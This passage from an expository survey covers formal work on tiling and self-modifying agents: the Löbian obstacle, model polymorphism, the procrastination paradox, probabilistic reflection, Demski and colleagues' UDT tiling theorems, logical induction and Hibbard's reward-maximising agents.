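When the successor proves something about κ, the lender may conclude the same thing about κ − 1, as long as κ is not zero. The paper calls this technique *parametric polymorphism*, and later work calls it *model polymorphism*.

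Induction on κ shows that the theory is consistent. If κ is 0, the axiom's premise is false, so the axiom is true whatever P is, and everything the theory proves is true for κ = 0. If κ is 1, the axiom is true because everything the theory proves about κ holds for κ − 1, which is 0. Everything the theory proves is therefore true for κ = 1 as well. The same step leads from 1 to 2, and so on, so the theory's theorems are true for every value of κ.

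To use the theory, the lender states its goal in terms of κ. On day $t$, it wants the business to stay solvent until day $t + \kappa$. Its successor takes over on day $t + 1$ and acts only on proofs that the business will stay solvent until day $(t + 1) + \kappa$. The lender has to replace κ by κ − 1 in whatever the successor proves, which gives

$$(t + 1) + (\kappa - 1) = t + \kappa.$$

This is the lender's own deadline, so it can approve the successor. Lowering κ takes a day off the deadline, and the successor's later start adds it back. If κ is 0, the lender's deadline is today, before the successor has done anything. The successor can approve the next agent in the same way, and no agent runs out of theories. Someone outside the system can set κ to a billion and conclude that the business will stay solvent for at least a billion days.

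It's less clear what the lender itself believes. It has proved that it will stay solvent until day $t + \kappa$, but it can't tell whether that day is today or a billion days away. So although $\kappa$ works in the proofs, it's hard to interpret as part of a rational agent's beliefs about the world.

Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, brought the technique closer to working software. Using HOL4, a program that checks proofs in higher-order logic (HOL), they constructed a model of HOL inside HOL and implemented a principle of the form "if P is provable, then P". To do so, they assumed that a *large cardinal* exists, an infinite set so large that standard set theory can't prove there is one. This assumption avoids Löb's theorem by making the theory that proves the principle stronger than the theory the principle is about, as with PA+1 and PA.

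The principle is useful only if a statement means the same inside the model as outside it. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that Fallenstein and Kumar could always arrange this, and that certain kinds of statements are then true in HOL itself if they are provable in the model. To implement model polymorphism as well, they had to assume an infinite hierarchy of large cardinals.

### The button that nobody presses

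Suppose an agent's goal is that somebody presses a button at least once, at any time. Each day, the current version of the agent can either press the button or leave it to its successor. It first considers leaving it, and it takes the first option that it can prove achieves the goal. The versions use theories from an infinite sequence like Herreshoff's, in which each theory proves that the next one is sound.

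On the first day, the agent reasons as follows in $T_0$:

1. Tomorrow's version will be able to press the button, so it will have at least one act that provably achieves the goal.
2. It will act only if $T_1$ proves that its act achieves the goal.
3. Whatever $T_1$ proves is true.
4. So whatever tomorrow's version does, somebody will press the button.
5. Leaving the button today therefore achieves the goal.

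It leaves the button unpressed. The next day, its successor reasons the same way about $T_2$ and doesn't press the button either. Every later version does the same, so the button is never pressed, which is known as the *procrastination paradox*.

No record of these agents would reveal a mistake. After a thousand days, the record shows that the agent left the button alone every day. This matches the plan to leave the button as long as a trustworthy successor will deal with it, and each successor was as trustworthy as its predecessor required. The record is also compatible with somebody pressing the button on day 1,001 or later. $T_0$ can prove for each day in turn that nobody presses the button on it, and can still prove that somebody presses it eventually, without contradicting itself. It treats the contradiction in ZF the same way.

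Consistency at every step therefore does not guarantee that the agents achieve the goal. Each agent has a valid proof, a successor that meets its standard and a clean record, but they all leave pressing the button to a successor. Soundness would have prevented this, since a sound theory can't prove that somebody presses the button if nobody does. But according to the theorem Yudkowsky reports, the theories in an infinite sequence can't all be sound if each proves the next one sound.

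The button does get pressed if the chain of trust has to end. An agent that starts with PA+3 and gives each successor a weaker theory can delay for at most three days, because the agent that reasons in PA can't approve a successor and has to press the button itself. A deadline of day 30 has a similar effect, because the version running that day can't leave the button to the next one.

The agent can also avoid the paradox without limiting its successors. Under parametric polymorphism, it may rely on a successor's proofs only if κ is greater than 0, which it can't prove. It therefore can't prove that leaving the button unpressed achieves the goal, so it presses the button. An agent that knows only that $T_1$ is consistent can't take step 3 either. *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems* reports that a modified waterfall, called the *consistency waterfall*, avoids both the Löbian obstacle and the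 paradox.

Another remedy is to change the goal so that it discounts the future. If pressing the button is worth half as much each day as it was the day before, an agent that compares the value of its options presses it at once. But discounting doesn't suit every goal. An agent that discounted the future steeply would have to treat a flourishing civilisation that ends after a million years as almost as good as one that continues, and few people would agree with that.

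The problem can also affect agents that use probabilities rather than proofs. *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* finds that such agents may be certain that somebody will eventually press the button even though none of them ever does.

### Copies and notebooks

The waterfall lets an agent trust a successor that uses the next theory in the sequence, but not one identical to itself. *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems* calls this difficulty the *AI suicide problem*. An agent with a strict safety requirement can't prove that it will be safe tomorrow, so it may prefer to shut itself down. A waterfall agent can avoid this by slightly changing its code and moving to the next theory, but it would have to do so every time it examined itself.

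Model polymorphism passes this test because the agent can approve an exact copy of itself for later decisions. According to the post, Yudkowsky objected that it passes only technically, since the agent's trust in its copy depends on the copy acting later.

| Approach | Possible successors | Does somebody press the button? | Can the agent approve its own unchanged future self? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ever weaker theories | Finitely many | Yes | No |
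| Marcello's waterfall | No limit | No | No |
| Consistency waterfall | No limit | Yes | No |
| Model polymorphism | No limit | Yes | Yes, for later decisions |

An agent may also have to trust its past self. Suppose the lender proves a theorem P, runs short of memory and writes P in a notebook. When it reads the entry a week later, it can conclude that P is provable, because it knows that it writes down only what it has proved. But by Löb's theorem it can't generally conclude that P is true, so it has to prove P again.

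Weaver suggested that the agent act on "P is provable" exactly as it would act on P, and do the same for "it is provable that P is provable" and any further repetitions. This gives the agent more kinds of theorem it can act on, so the lender can use its notebook. The agent never adds P itself to its theorems on these grounds, because doing so would make its theory inconsistent.

The lender runs into trouble again if it sees a copy of itself facing the same difficult decision and wants to save time by imitating it. The lender knows the copy has proved its act safe at some number of removes, but can't tell how many by watching. Weaver's suggestion requires a particular number, so it doesn't justify imitating the copy. *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems* adds that Weaver's suggestion doesn't solve the original Löbian obstacle either. Model polymorphism also fails here, because it lets the agent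 trust its copy about later decisions but not about the present one.

Perhaps an agent shouldn't imitate its copy anyway. A commenter on the post imagined a perfect predictor that tells the agent it will take a certain act. The agent knows that it takes only safe acts, so it concludes that this one is safe and takes it, and the prediction comes true. The predictor could have named any act. The commenter proposed that each decision must have been checked by some particular version of the agent. The author then revised the problem so that the copy decides without imitating anyone else. An endless chain of imitators would have the same fault as the agents with the button, because each imitator would leave the checking to another.

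In his 2013 paper, Weaver also took a more formal approach, adding to PA a predicate for what an agent may assert. The theory doesn't assume that every statement is or is not assertible, and this weaker logic blocks the usual paradoxes. Weaver showed that if such a theory's arithmetical theorems are true, the theory in effect verifies its own soundness, and he used it to resolve puzzles about agents with permission to act under exact conditions. Delegating action to another agent remained harder. He found Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's constructions clever but thought they had "a nonstandard flavor".

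### Does the obstacle matter for real systems?

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agents differ greatly from any practical AI system, as the announcement of their paper acknowledges. The agents reason by strict proof about a world they can describe in exact logical terms. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* nevertheless gives two reasons to study them.

One concerns risks that accumulate. Suppose each change that an agent makes to itself has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of ruining its goals. After a thousand changes, the chance that its goals have survived is

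$$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37.$$

Statistical tests, such as measuring average performance on sample problems, leave some risk of error at every change, and that risk accumulates. With proofs, if the axioms are true, every proved statement is true, however many there are. If there were a 5% chance that the axioms were false, the risk from this source would still be 5% after a million changes. Proof also suits self-modification, at least at first, because a program that rewrites itself works inside a computer chip, which is far more predictable than the outside world.

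The other reason is that researchers who can't solve a simplified problem are unlikely to solve the real one. Nobody can build a machine that plays perfect chess by examining every possible game, but someone who couldn't describe such a machine wouldn't understand chess well enough to build a practical one.

In the comments on the post, a critic replied that there are many ways to model a self-improving system, and no evident reason to prefer this one. Other models could include the Chinese economy, or a chess program that adjusts its strategy by seeing which settings win more games. A paper on how to stop China's output from falling probably wouldn't help anyone build safe AI. The critic suggested that there might be 10<sup>10</sup> equally plausible models, in which case work on any one of them would almost certainly be irrelevant. The critic thought it would be better to wait until the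 shape of advanced AI became clear, and meanwhile to help capable and well-intentioned people into positions of influence.

Yudkowsky answered that the paper was a way to get started on a hard question. A formal model lets people state exactly what it can't do. For example, logical proof is monotonic, so new premises never remove an old conclusion, whereas in probabilistic reasoning new evidence can make a likely statement unlikely. An agent in which one component suggests actions and another verifies them by proof therefore has no direct counterpart among agents that maximise expected utility. Yudkowsky said he would count it as progress if someone listed five important properties the design lacked, and that he would welcome a paper on how an economy could build another economy with the same basic prices.

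This defends the work as research, but it doesn't address the critic's question about priorities. A model can be a good place to start even if working on it is less likely to reduce risk than other uses of the same effort. The argument from accumulating risk is more specific, and it gives a reason to want a checking method whose errors don't add up from one change to the next, whatever the rest of the system looks like. But such a method need not involve an agent that proves its own theory sound.

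A designer could, for instance, fix the proof checker permanently and let the agent change only the parts that search for proofs. The agent would never have to justify the checker, because it couldn't replace it. The designers would have to trust the checker instead, and they can accept that PA is sound even though PA can't prove it. But the agent could never improve its basic logic. A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators* proposed something similar in 2024. He thought the Löbian obstacle mattered for a system that improves every part of itself until it becomes superintelligent, but he was more enthusiastic about research that assumes a fixed top level in the learning algorithm, which avoids much of the difficulty and might still allow very capable systems.

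Other commenters on the 2013 post doubted that self-modification was a separate topic. One pointed out that humans are intelligent and have little trouble with Löb's theorem, since they can't rewrite themselves much. Another objected that any agent that takes in information is constantly modifying itself. A third thought the important difference was that most programs don't reason about how they will change, whereas a sophisticated agent should be able to examine itself, see that new evidence will alter its beliefs, and judge whether its decisions will improve as a result. On this view, the obstacle could affect even an agent that never edits its code, if it tries to justify relying on its own future reasoning.

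The obstacle may also depend on using proof as the standard. Armstrong noted in 2013 that it doesn't apply to agents that reason probabilistically, though Demski and colleagues add that he did not show that such agents tile.

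## Trusting a successor by expected value

An agent that acts only on proofs can't leave decisions to an equally capable successor, because it can't prove that whatever the successor proves is true. An agent that acts on probabilities can leave a decision to its successor if it expects the result to be at least as good as anything it could arrange now. In 2025, Demski and colleagues proved that some probabilistic agents have no incentive to modify themselves, though only under strong assumptions about what the agents know about their own choices.

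### Löb's theorem with probabilities

An agent that assigns probabilities to statements about its own probabilities runs into a paradox. Suppose a lender assigns a probability to the statement "The lender gives this statement a probability below 30%." The statement is false if the lender gives it 30% and true if the lender gives it 29%. So a lender that knew its own probabilities exactly would know whether the statement was true, and should have given it 0% or 100%.

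In 2013, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz avoided the paradox by making the agent's knowledge of its own probabilities slightly imprecise. Under their approach, the lender gives the statement a probability of 30%. It is certain that this figure lies between 29.99% and 30.01%, and within any narrower bounds around 30%, but it doesn't know on which side of 30% the figure falls. It thinks there is a 30% chance that the figure is slightly below 30%, which is exactly the probability it must give the statement. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, a post about the result, introduced it as a new approach to the Löbian obstacle.

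The blur also blocks the proof of Löb's theorem, which requires that whenever a theory proves a statement, it can also prove that it has done so. In the probabilistic version, a lender that assigns a statement a probability of at least 90% can be certain only that it assigns at least some figure below 90%, such as 89.99%.

Suppose the lender can prove "if I give P at least 80%, then P is true". As in Löb's proof, it forms a sentence L that is equivalent to "if I give L at least 90%, then P". By repeating the earlier steps, it can prove

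> If I give L at least 90.01%, then P.

In the original proof, the statement reached at this point was L itself, so the theory had proved L, and P followed. Here L mentions 90%, but the lender's result mentions 90.01%. The lender can make the difference arbitrarily small but can't remove it, so it never proves L.

The failed proof leaves open whether a probabilistic Löb's theorem is true, but a counterexample shows that it is false. Suppose the lender has proved that giving away the whole vault is not safe, and so gives "not safe" a probability close to 1. It knows that its probabilities for a statement and its negation add up to 1, so it can prove that it gives "safe" less than 90%. It can then prove the sentence "if I give 'safe' at least 90%, then giving the vault away is safe", because it can prove that the premise is false. A probabilistic Löb's theorem would then let the lender prove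 that giving the vault away is safe, which it has already disproved.

A lender that relies on proof can't reason this way, because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory of the kind it uses can't prove of even one statement that the statement has no proof in that theory.

Armstrong made this argument in 2013. It removes one reason trust seemed impossible, but a lender still needs some reason to trust its successor. A later essay, *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic*, returned to the subject with a question related to Henkin's, about what we can conclude about a sentence that asserts that it is probably true.

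The probabilities are also hard to obtain. Christiano and his co-authors used a fixed-point theorem to show that suitable probabilities exist, but the theorem does not give a way to calculate them. In the discussion of *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, a reader objected that the result does not show these probabilities to be definable in the agent's own language, and suspected that it relied on an outside language to avoid the paradox. *Seeking Collaborators* compares such tools to prophecy because they give a computation advance access to the output of any computation, including its own. An agent with one could trust its successor by foreseeing everything the successor will do, which the Vingean principle rules out.

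### Replacing self-modifications by their effects

*Understanding Trust* (Demski and colleagues, 2025) gives each self-modifying action $a$ a list of the observation-action pairs it forces, written $\text{mod}(a)$, and a harmless look-alike, written $\hat a$, which an onlooker cannot distinguish from $a$. If $a$ is a robot altering its circuits with a soldering iron, $\hat a$ is the robot pretending to do so.

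Suppose a lender has this policy for two of its observations:

- On Monday, when a clean partner asks, lend and rewire yourself to refuse Tuesday's stranger.
- On Tuesday, when a stranger offers security, lend.

The policy says to lend on Tuesday, but the lender will refuse, because Monday's rewiring overrides the second line. To find out how the lender really behaves, one replaces Monday's action by its look-alike and writes the forced refusal into Tuesday's line. If the policy $\pi$ takes the self-modifying action $a$ at observation $o$, the new policy responds to any observation $o'$ with

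$$\begin{cases} \hat a & \text{if } o' = o, \\ a' & \text{if } (o', a') \in \text{mod}(a), \\ \pi(o') & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Repeating this step until no self-modifying actions remain gives the *effective policy*, $\text{eff}(\pi)$. It produces the same outward behaviour without any self-modification.

Some collections of actions have no clear effective policy. Monday's action might replace Tuesday's with a self-modifying action that restores Monday's original action, so the replacements never end. Or one action might force the lender to refuse a stranger while another forces it to lend to him, so the outcome depends on the order of the replacements. The model therefore allows only decision problems in which every policy has exactly one effective policy.

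The model's ban on changing past actions is also necessary, because without it the replacement step could alter a loan the lender had already made.

Demski and colleagues doubt that this is the best approach, partly because it makes every self-modification certain to work. The changes an action makes in the model also can't depend on the current policy, since the action always forces the same pairs.

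### Two versions of updateless decision theory

Let $\pi^*$ be the policy the agent actually follows, $p$ its prior, $u$ its utility and $A_o$ the actions available at observation $o$. The first version of UDT, now called *UDT 1.0*, chooses

$$\pi^*(o) = \underset{a \in A_o}{\text{argmax}}\ \mathbb{E}_p\big(u \mid \pi^*(o) = a\big).$$

$\mathbb{E}_p$ is the expected value under the prior, and "argmax" picks the action that maximizes it. The agent supposes "I respond to $o$ with $a$" and uses its prior to calculate the expected value. The calculation includes the value of this response in worlds where the agent never observes $o$, because the agent does not suppose that $o$ has happened.

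Wei Dai corrected a flaw in this version in 2010. *UDT 1.1* chooses the whole policy in one step:

$$\pi^* = \underset{\pi \in \Pi}{\text{argmax}}\ \mathbb{E}_p\big(u \mid \pi^* = \pi\big),$$

where $\Pi$ is the set of all policies. Both definitions mention $\pi^*$ on each side, but a program can follow them because it can contain a description of its own code.

The flaw appears when an agent has to coordinate with itself. In the *two-button problem*, somebody explains the rules to an agent and asks it to press a red or a green button. They then erase its memory of the press, tell it that this is the second time, and ask again. The agent still remembers the payments:

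| | Other press is red | Other press is green |
|---|---|---|
| This press is red | \$5 | \$0 |
| This press is green | \$0 | \$10 |

Pressing green twice is best. But a UDT 1.0 agent considers one press at a time and relies on its prior for the other. Suppose it is 90% sure that its other press is red, whichever button it presses now. It expects 0.9 × \$5 = \$4.50 from red and 0.1 × \$10 = \$1 from green, so it presses red. It reasons the same way the second time and earns \$5. Its belief about the other press was true, so it sees no evidence against it. The agent presses red whenever it thinks the other press is more than two-thirds likely to be red.

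A UDT 1.1 agent compares the four possible policies, which earn \$10, \$5, \$0 and \$0, and chooses green twice. A UDT 1.0 agent would do the same if nobody told it which press it was making, because both presses would then be responses to the same observation and a single choice would determine both.

Suppose the UDT 1.0 agent has an extra action at the first press: it can press green and fix the second press as green. This is worth \$10 for certain, compared with \$4.50 for pressing red. The agent therefore wants to modify itself and, by its own estimate, would pay up to \$5.50 to do so. This shows that UDT 1.0 doesn't tile in general, so any theorem that it tiles has to exclude problems like this one.

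### Fair problems and easy tiling

Every tiling theorem also has to exclude problems that penalize tiling directly. For example, a borrower might pay a bonus to any lender that has edited its own code, regardless of how the lender treats him. Almost any lender would then want to edit itself, so we could infer nothing about its decision theory from that choice.

In a *fair* problem, success depends on what the agent does or would do. Demski and colleagues say that punishing agents for walking east would be fair, since an agent can walk another way, but punishing them for being written in C++ rather than Python would be unfair. A predictor that fills boxes according to the agent's choices can be fair. They formalize fairness as *Policy Fairness*, the assumption that any two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility.

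By the first theorem, a UDT 1.1 agent never strictly prefers a self-modifying policy under Policy Fairness. The effective policy of a self-modifying policy contains no self-modification and is its own effective policy. Because the two policies share an effective policy, they are equally good under Policy Fairness, so the agent can always do as well without modifying itself.

The agent may still modify itself when there is a tie, which is consistent with the paper's definition of trust as having no preference for modification. A larger weakness is that the agent in this theorem never has to trust a successor, because it chooses its entire policy in a single calculation, including what it will do in every situation it could face. No real agent can do this, and the Vingean principle requires trust without such a calculation.

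UDT 1.0 is more realistic because the agent works out each response when it needs it and can be uncertain about its other responses. For the second theorem, Demski and colleagues add an assumption called *Policy Coordination*. Under this assumption, if some policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each action in that policy, considered on its own, must look at least as good as the agent's own action at the same observation. The two-button problem violates this because pressing green twice is better than pressing red twice, but a single press of green looks worse than a single press of red.

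Under Policy Fairness and Policy Coordination, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. Suppose it did strictly prefer one at observation $o$. Policy Fairness implies that the agent's effective policy is as good as its actual policy. Policy Coordination then implies that the effective policy's action at $o$ looks at least as good as the self-modifying one. Since the effective policy contains only non-self-modifying actions, this contradicts the strict preference.

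The result is correct but explains little, because the agent's trust in itself depends on the theorem's assumption that its individual choices add up to a good policy. Demski and colleagues call this a "bold and unjustifiable assumption". They wanted a theorem in which the agent comes to trust its successor by reasoning about how it decides.

### The third theorem, line by line

The third theorem also concerns UDT 1.0. It replaces Policy Fairness and Policy Coordination with five assumptions:

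- *Limited Self-Modification*: a self-modifying action forces exactly one observation-action pair. It can't force another self-modifying action or change its own pair.
- *Fine-Grained Fairness*: a self-modifying action is worth exactly as much as its look-alike would be if the policy already contained the forced action.
- *Faith in Joint Argmax*: suppose the agent will respond to another observation with whichever action belongs to the best pair of responses. It expects at least as much from this as that best pair is worth.
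- *Action Coordination*: the agent is certain that the response that looks best by itself at the other observation also belongs to the best pair.
- *Knowledge of Decision Procedure*: the agent is certain that it follows UDT 1.0.

Several of these depend on the difference between an action and a description of it. A lender can be certain that it will lend to "the applicant with the best accounts" without knowing who that is. Under Knowledge of Decision Procedure, the agent is likewise certain that it will take the action with the highest expected value, but it may not know which action that is.

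Let $m$ be a self-modifying action at observation $o$ that forces action $f$ at another observation $o'$. Write $V(x)$ for the utility the agent expects if it responds to $o$ with $x$, and $W(x, y)$ for the utility it expects if it also responds to $o'$ with $y$. Let $N$ be the set of actions that don't modify the agent. Finally, let $J$ be the description "whichever response to $o'$ belongs to the best pair", and $S$ the description "whichever response to $o'$ looks best by itself". The proof is

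$$\begin{aligned}
V(m) &= W(\hat m, f) & (1)\\
&\leq \max_{x \in N} W(x, f) & (2)\\
&\leq \max_{y}\,\max_{x \in N} W(x, y) & (3)\\
&\leq \max_{x \in N} W(x, J) & (4)\\
&= \max_{x \in N} W(x, S) & (5)\\
&= \max_{x \in N} V(x). & (6)
\end{aligned}$$

1. Modifying itself is worth as much as pretending to and having $f$ in the policy anyway. This is Fine-Grained Fairness, and Limited Self-Modification ensures that $f$ is the only forced action.
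2. The look-alike $\hat m$ is one of the actions in $N$, so the best action in $N$ is at least as good.
3. The forced action $f$ is one possible response to $o'$, so the best response is at least as good. The right-hand side is now the value of the best pair.
4. By Faith in Joint Argmax, the agent expects at least this much when it knows the second response only as "whichever belongs to the best pair".
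5. By Action Coordination, the agent is certain that $J$ and $S$ describe the same response, so it may replace one by the other.
6. By Knowledge of Decision Procedure, the agent was already certain that it would respond to $o'$ with whatever looks best there. Supposing it again changes nothing, so the agent can drop the supposition.

The chain implies that $m$ is worth no more than the best action that doesn't modify the agent. The agent trusts the successor without predicting its action, because both follow the same decision rule. The proof-based lender similarly hoped to trust a successor that used the same theory.

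The two-button agent shows where the argument can fail. For the action "press green and fix green", lines 1 to 3 all equal \$10. Line 4 also equals \$10 if the agent can see that two greens are the best pair. But the agent is 90% sure that it will find red best at the other press, so line 5 drops to \$4.50. Action Coordination is false for this agent, and the modification looks better.

An earlier version of the theorem, in an appendix to the paper, requires that learning about one response never change which response is best elsewhere. The two-button problem violates this condition whatever the agent's prior, because the best button to press is the one that matches the color of the other press. Action Coordination requires only that the agent's separate choices lead to the best pair, so the value of one choice can depend on the other.

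### Knowing how good a future choice will be

If the agent's prior instead makes it 90% sure that its other press is *green*, it expects 0.9 × \$10 = \$9 from green and \$0.50 from red. It will press green both times and earn \$10, so it has no coordination problem. But it still prefers to modify itself, because pressing green and fixing green is worth \$10 for certain, even though the modification wouldn't change what it does.

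This agent lacks certainty that the theorem requires, and the assumption it violates depends on what it is uncertain about. If it knows that two greens are the best pair but is only 90% sure that its next choice will be green, it violates Action Coordination. If it is sure that its next choice will belong to the best pair but hasn't worked out which choice that is, it violates Faith in Joint Argmax. In that case, it values "green, and whichever press belongs to the best pair" at \$9, although the best pair is worth \$10.

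So the agent must not underestimate the value of its successor's choice by even a penny, though it needn't know what that choice will be. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and call it almost a violation of the Vingean principle. A lender that could calculate its expectations instantly would easily satisfy the assumption, but it could also calculate its successor's choice. The assumption is hard to justify for a lender that can't calculate its expectations instantly.

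The assumption is also one-sided, since it rules out agents that underestimate their future choices but allows those that overestimate them. A lender that wrongly believes its later judgement will be superb can satisfy the assumption, and will not want to interfere with its later choices. The theorem establishes that the agent is content with its successor, but the agent may be content for bad reasons. The lender from the imaginary-kingdom example, which follows an absurd prior for ever, could meet every condition of the theorem.

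Limited Self-Modification is a severe restriction too. Adopting a rule usually means changing the response to several observations. A single permitted action could install rule D, which fixes one response, but not rule C, which fixes two. Replacing UDT 1.0 with another decision method would change far more of the policy. The theorem therefore shows only that the agent has no incentive to fix a particular later response, not that it would turn down a new decision theory.

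Demski and colleagues expect that a better proof could relax this restriction a good deal but not remove it. An agent that learns from experience can't find out how good a permanent change to itself is, because the change never stops having consequences.

Every expectation in the proof also uses the same prior and utility function. Irene's values change between morning and dinner, so the theorem gives her no reason to trust her later self.

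Demski has since relaxed the assumption that modifications always work. His *Understanding Trust Project Update* of January 2026 describes a follow-up paper, *Communication & Trust*, which he wrote for the 2025 meeting of ILIAD, an AI alignment theory conference. *Understanding Trust* treated self-modifying actions as a separate class whose effects the agent knows for certain. In *Communication & Trust*, the agent believes that every action has some chance of disrupting its computation. This suits accidents like the Mars rover's collision with a rock, where nobody chose a self-modification. He considers it an incremental improvement.

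### Beliefs that take time to compute

The proof uses nested expectations, so the agent must assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. Christiano and his co-authors showed how to do this without contradiction, but a real agent can't calculate the probabilities they defined. Demski and colleagues instead use *logical induction*, a theory that Scott Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Andrew Critch, Soares and Jessica Taylor published in 2016.

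Logical induction concerns *computational uncertainty*, the uncertainty of someone who has all the relevant facts but hasn't finished thinking them through. For example, a lender may have a borrower's complete accounts and still not know whether they balance. Traditional probability theory ignores this kind of uncertainty. A common defence of the theory is that anyone who violates the laws of probability is open to a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that they would accept one at a time but that together guarantee a loss. This argument assumes that the bookmaker knows no more than the person betting. A bookmaker who has already added up the accounts can win money from a sensible lender who hasn't.

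Logical induction therefore sets a standard that a thinker of limited power can meet. It treats the thinker's probabilities as prices in a market where simple, fast programs buy and sell statements. The thinker meets the standard if no such program can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. Such a thinker, called a *logical inductor*, may start with almost any beliefs. In the long run, it assigns probabilities approaching 1 to statements it can prove, and its probabilities match how often things turn out to be true.

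A logical inductor also learns to trust its later beliefs. Suppose the lender thinks its probability that Ada's accounts balance is equally likely to be 90% or 60% on Friday. Its probability today should then be 75%, the average of the two. If it learned today that Friday's figure will be 90%, it should move to 90% at once. The proof-based lender wanted roughly this principle, which would let it accept any statement its successor accepts, but could not have it.

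An agent can trust its successor's beliefs without trusting its choices. The two-button agent, for example, could agree with every probability its other self assigns and still want to choose which button that self presses.

When UDT uses logical induction, the agent's beliefs change as it thinks, even if it sees nothing new. Demski and colleagues therefore count the agent's entire list of probabilities as its observation. An updateless agent has to weigh all the observations it might have made. But a statement that describes a complete list of probabilities is much longer than any statement on the list, so the logical inductor has no meaningful probability for it.

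The paper sketches a repair from unpublished work by Sam Eisenstat. Eisenstat sets the prices of these long statements so that each change in the market looks like an ordinary update on evidence, where the evidence is the new list of prices. But his conditions are too weak, because the agent could satisfy them by being certain that tomorrow's prices will be the same as today's. It would then have assigned zero probability to every change that actually happened.

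The agent must also form sensible expectations about acts it may never perform. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* shows that logical induction doesn't guarantee that an agent facing the five-and-ten problem ends up taking the \$10. An agent that believes the \$10 bill is worthless never takes it, so no trader in the inductor's market ever collects on a bet against that belief. The post's other obstacle is that a logical inductor has no way to be updateless about the results of its own calculations.

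Demski and Martín Soto worked on extra conditions that would make a version of UDT possible in this setting. According to *Understanding Trust*, the version they reached in 2023 was not very good and did not lead to a tiling theorem. The paper conjectures that two conditions would help. The first is that expectations add up, so the expected value of two loans together is the sum of their separate expected values. The second is that if the agent believes a general statement, it believes the particular cases to the same extent, even when those cases are too long for the market to price. *Seeking Collaborators* also mentions a limited tiling result for decisions based on logical induction.

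### Errors that fade on average

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* tries to relax the strongest assumption in the third theorem. It is an unreviewed web manuscript with no named author or date, though it cites a manuscript from September 2025. Its claims deserve more caution than the 2025 theorems, which their own authors call "mathematical sketches".

The manuscript begins with a simple and useful point. Suppose Faith in Joint Argmax fails by at most some amount $\varepsilon$, so that the agent may undervalue its future choice by that much. Faith enters the proof only at line 4, and nothing after that line enlarges the error. A self-modifying action can therefore look better than the best alternative by at most $\varepsilon$:

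$$V(m) \leq \max_{x \in N} V(x) + \varepsilon.$$

The agent that was sure its other press would belong to the best pair, but only 90% sure that this meant green, undervalued its choice by \$1, so the modification looked exactly \$1 better. An agent that only slightly undervalues its successor only slightly prefers to modify it.

The manuscript has the agent face the same choice repeatedly so that the error shrinks. It takes its agent from Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer's *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023), which drops the usual assumption that an agent can carry out every relevant calculation. The agent considers competing hypotheses, each of which recommends actions and promises a payoff. If a hypothesis promises more than the agent expects to earn, the agent has to keep testing it until its record of falling short justifies ignoring it. In the long run, the agent must also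 not expect more than it earns.

If $\varepsilon_t$ is the amount lost in round $t$ by not choosing the best pair of actions, the manuscript argues that

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon_t \to 0$$

as the number of rounds $T$ grows. It treats mistakes about Action Coordination and Knowledge of Decision Procedure in a similar way and concludes that the agent's average preference for modifying itself also approaches zero.

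An agent's average error can approach zero even if it never stops making errors. Suppose the agent undervalues its successor by \$1 in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. After 10,000 rounds it has made this error 100 times, so the average error is one cent, but it will still prefer to modify itself again at round 10,201. This hardly matters for a series of small loans, but if an agent can permanently rewrite itself, one such round may be enough to replace the old policy for good, since the successor may not return to it in the next round.

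The argument also needs a condition on how the agent's choices depend on each other. In the basic version, what the agent does at one observation must carry no information about what it does at the other. The manuscript offers two ways to avoid this:

- The agent's actual response to one observation must be the best one whatever it does at the other. Pressing green fails this test in the two-button problem, because red is better if the other press is red. Where the test does succeed, the agent may still settle on a policy that is not the best overall.
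- The agent commits itself to trying every pair of actions again and again, but more and more rarely. A two-button agent would eventually try green twice and discover the \$10. To learn what a self-modification is worth, it can try the look-alike together with the action that the modification would force, so it never has to modify itself for the sake of the experiment.

The commitment to explore gives the stronger result, but it requires the same problem to recur forever with constant average payoffs. The result therefore doesn't apply to a lender that adopts a rule once and lives with it. The agent in the manuscript also picks both actions of a pair from a single table of estimates in each round. This is closer to UDT 1.1, which chooses everything together and already handled the two buttons, so it is less clear that the result explains how separate decisions come to trust each other.

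Limited Self-Modification still applies, and the predecessor and successor share one set of prices. The manuscript leaves open the case of a successor that does its own thinking and so has its own prices.

Demski's current work starts from there. In a reply beneath *Seeking Collaborators*, apparently his, he says he has lost interest in the Löbian approach because results about probabilities look strong enough and their solutions less suspicious. According to *Abram Demski*, a profile published by MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers, he has also put less weight on perfecting UDT. He now studies agents that update on what they learn. He uses one logical inductor to represent the progress of human science and philosophy and another to represent the progress of AI, and asks when the first should trust the second. The two inductors share neither prices nor a prior, and trust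 between them cannot be justified as it was in the third theorem, by arguing that both parties are running the same procedure.

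## Self-modification in reward-maximising and learning programs

The third tiling theorem allowed an agent to fix only one later response, but earlier work on reward-maximising agents had allowed much more. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) studied an agent that can replace its whole policy, including the policy's goal, at every step, and proved that it never makes such a replacement.

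Hibbard's agent chooses an act together with its next policy, as in the later model by Everitt and colleagues. If policy $\pi$ responds to the history $h$ with the act $a'$ and the next policy $\pi'$, its value is

$$v(\pi, h) = u(h) + \gamma\, v(\pi', ha').$$

Here $u$ gives each history a utility between 0 and 1, and the discount factor $\gamma$, which is below 1, makes later utility count for less. The ideal agent, $\pi^*$, chooses the action and next policy that together have the highest expected value. It keeps $\pi^*$ whenever doing so is among the best options.

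An agent following $\pi^*$ can't do strictly better by switching to another policy, whatever its history. The expected value of a switch is an average over what the agent might observe next, so the switch could only help if the other policy did strictly better than $\pi^*$ after at least one of those observations. No policy can, because $\pi^*$ takes the best available pair after every observation.

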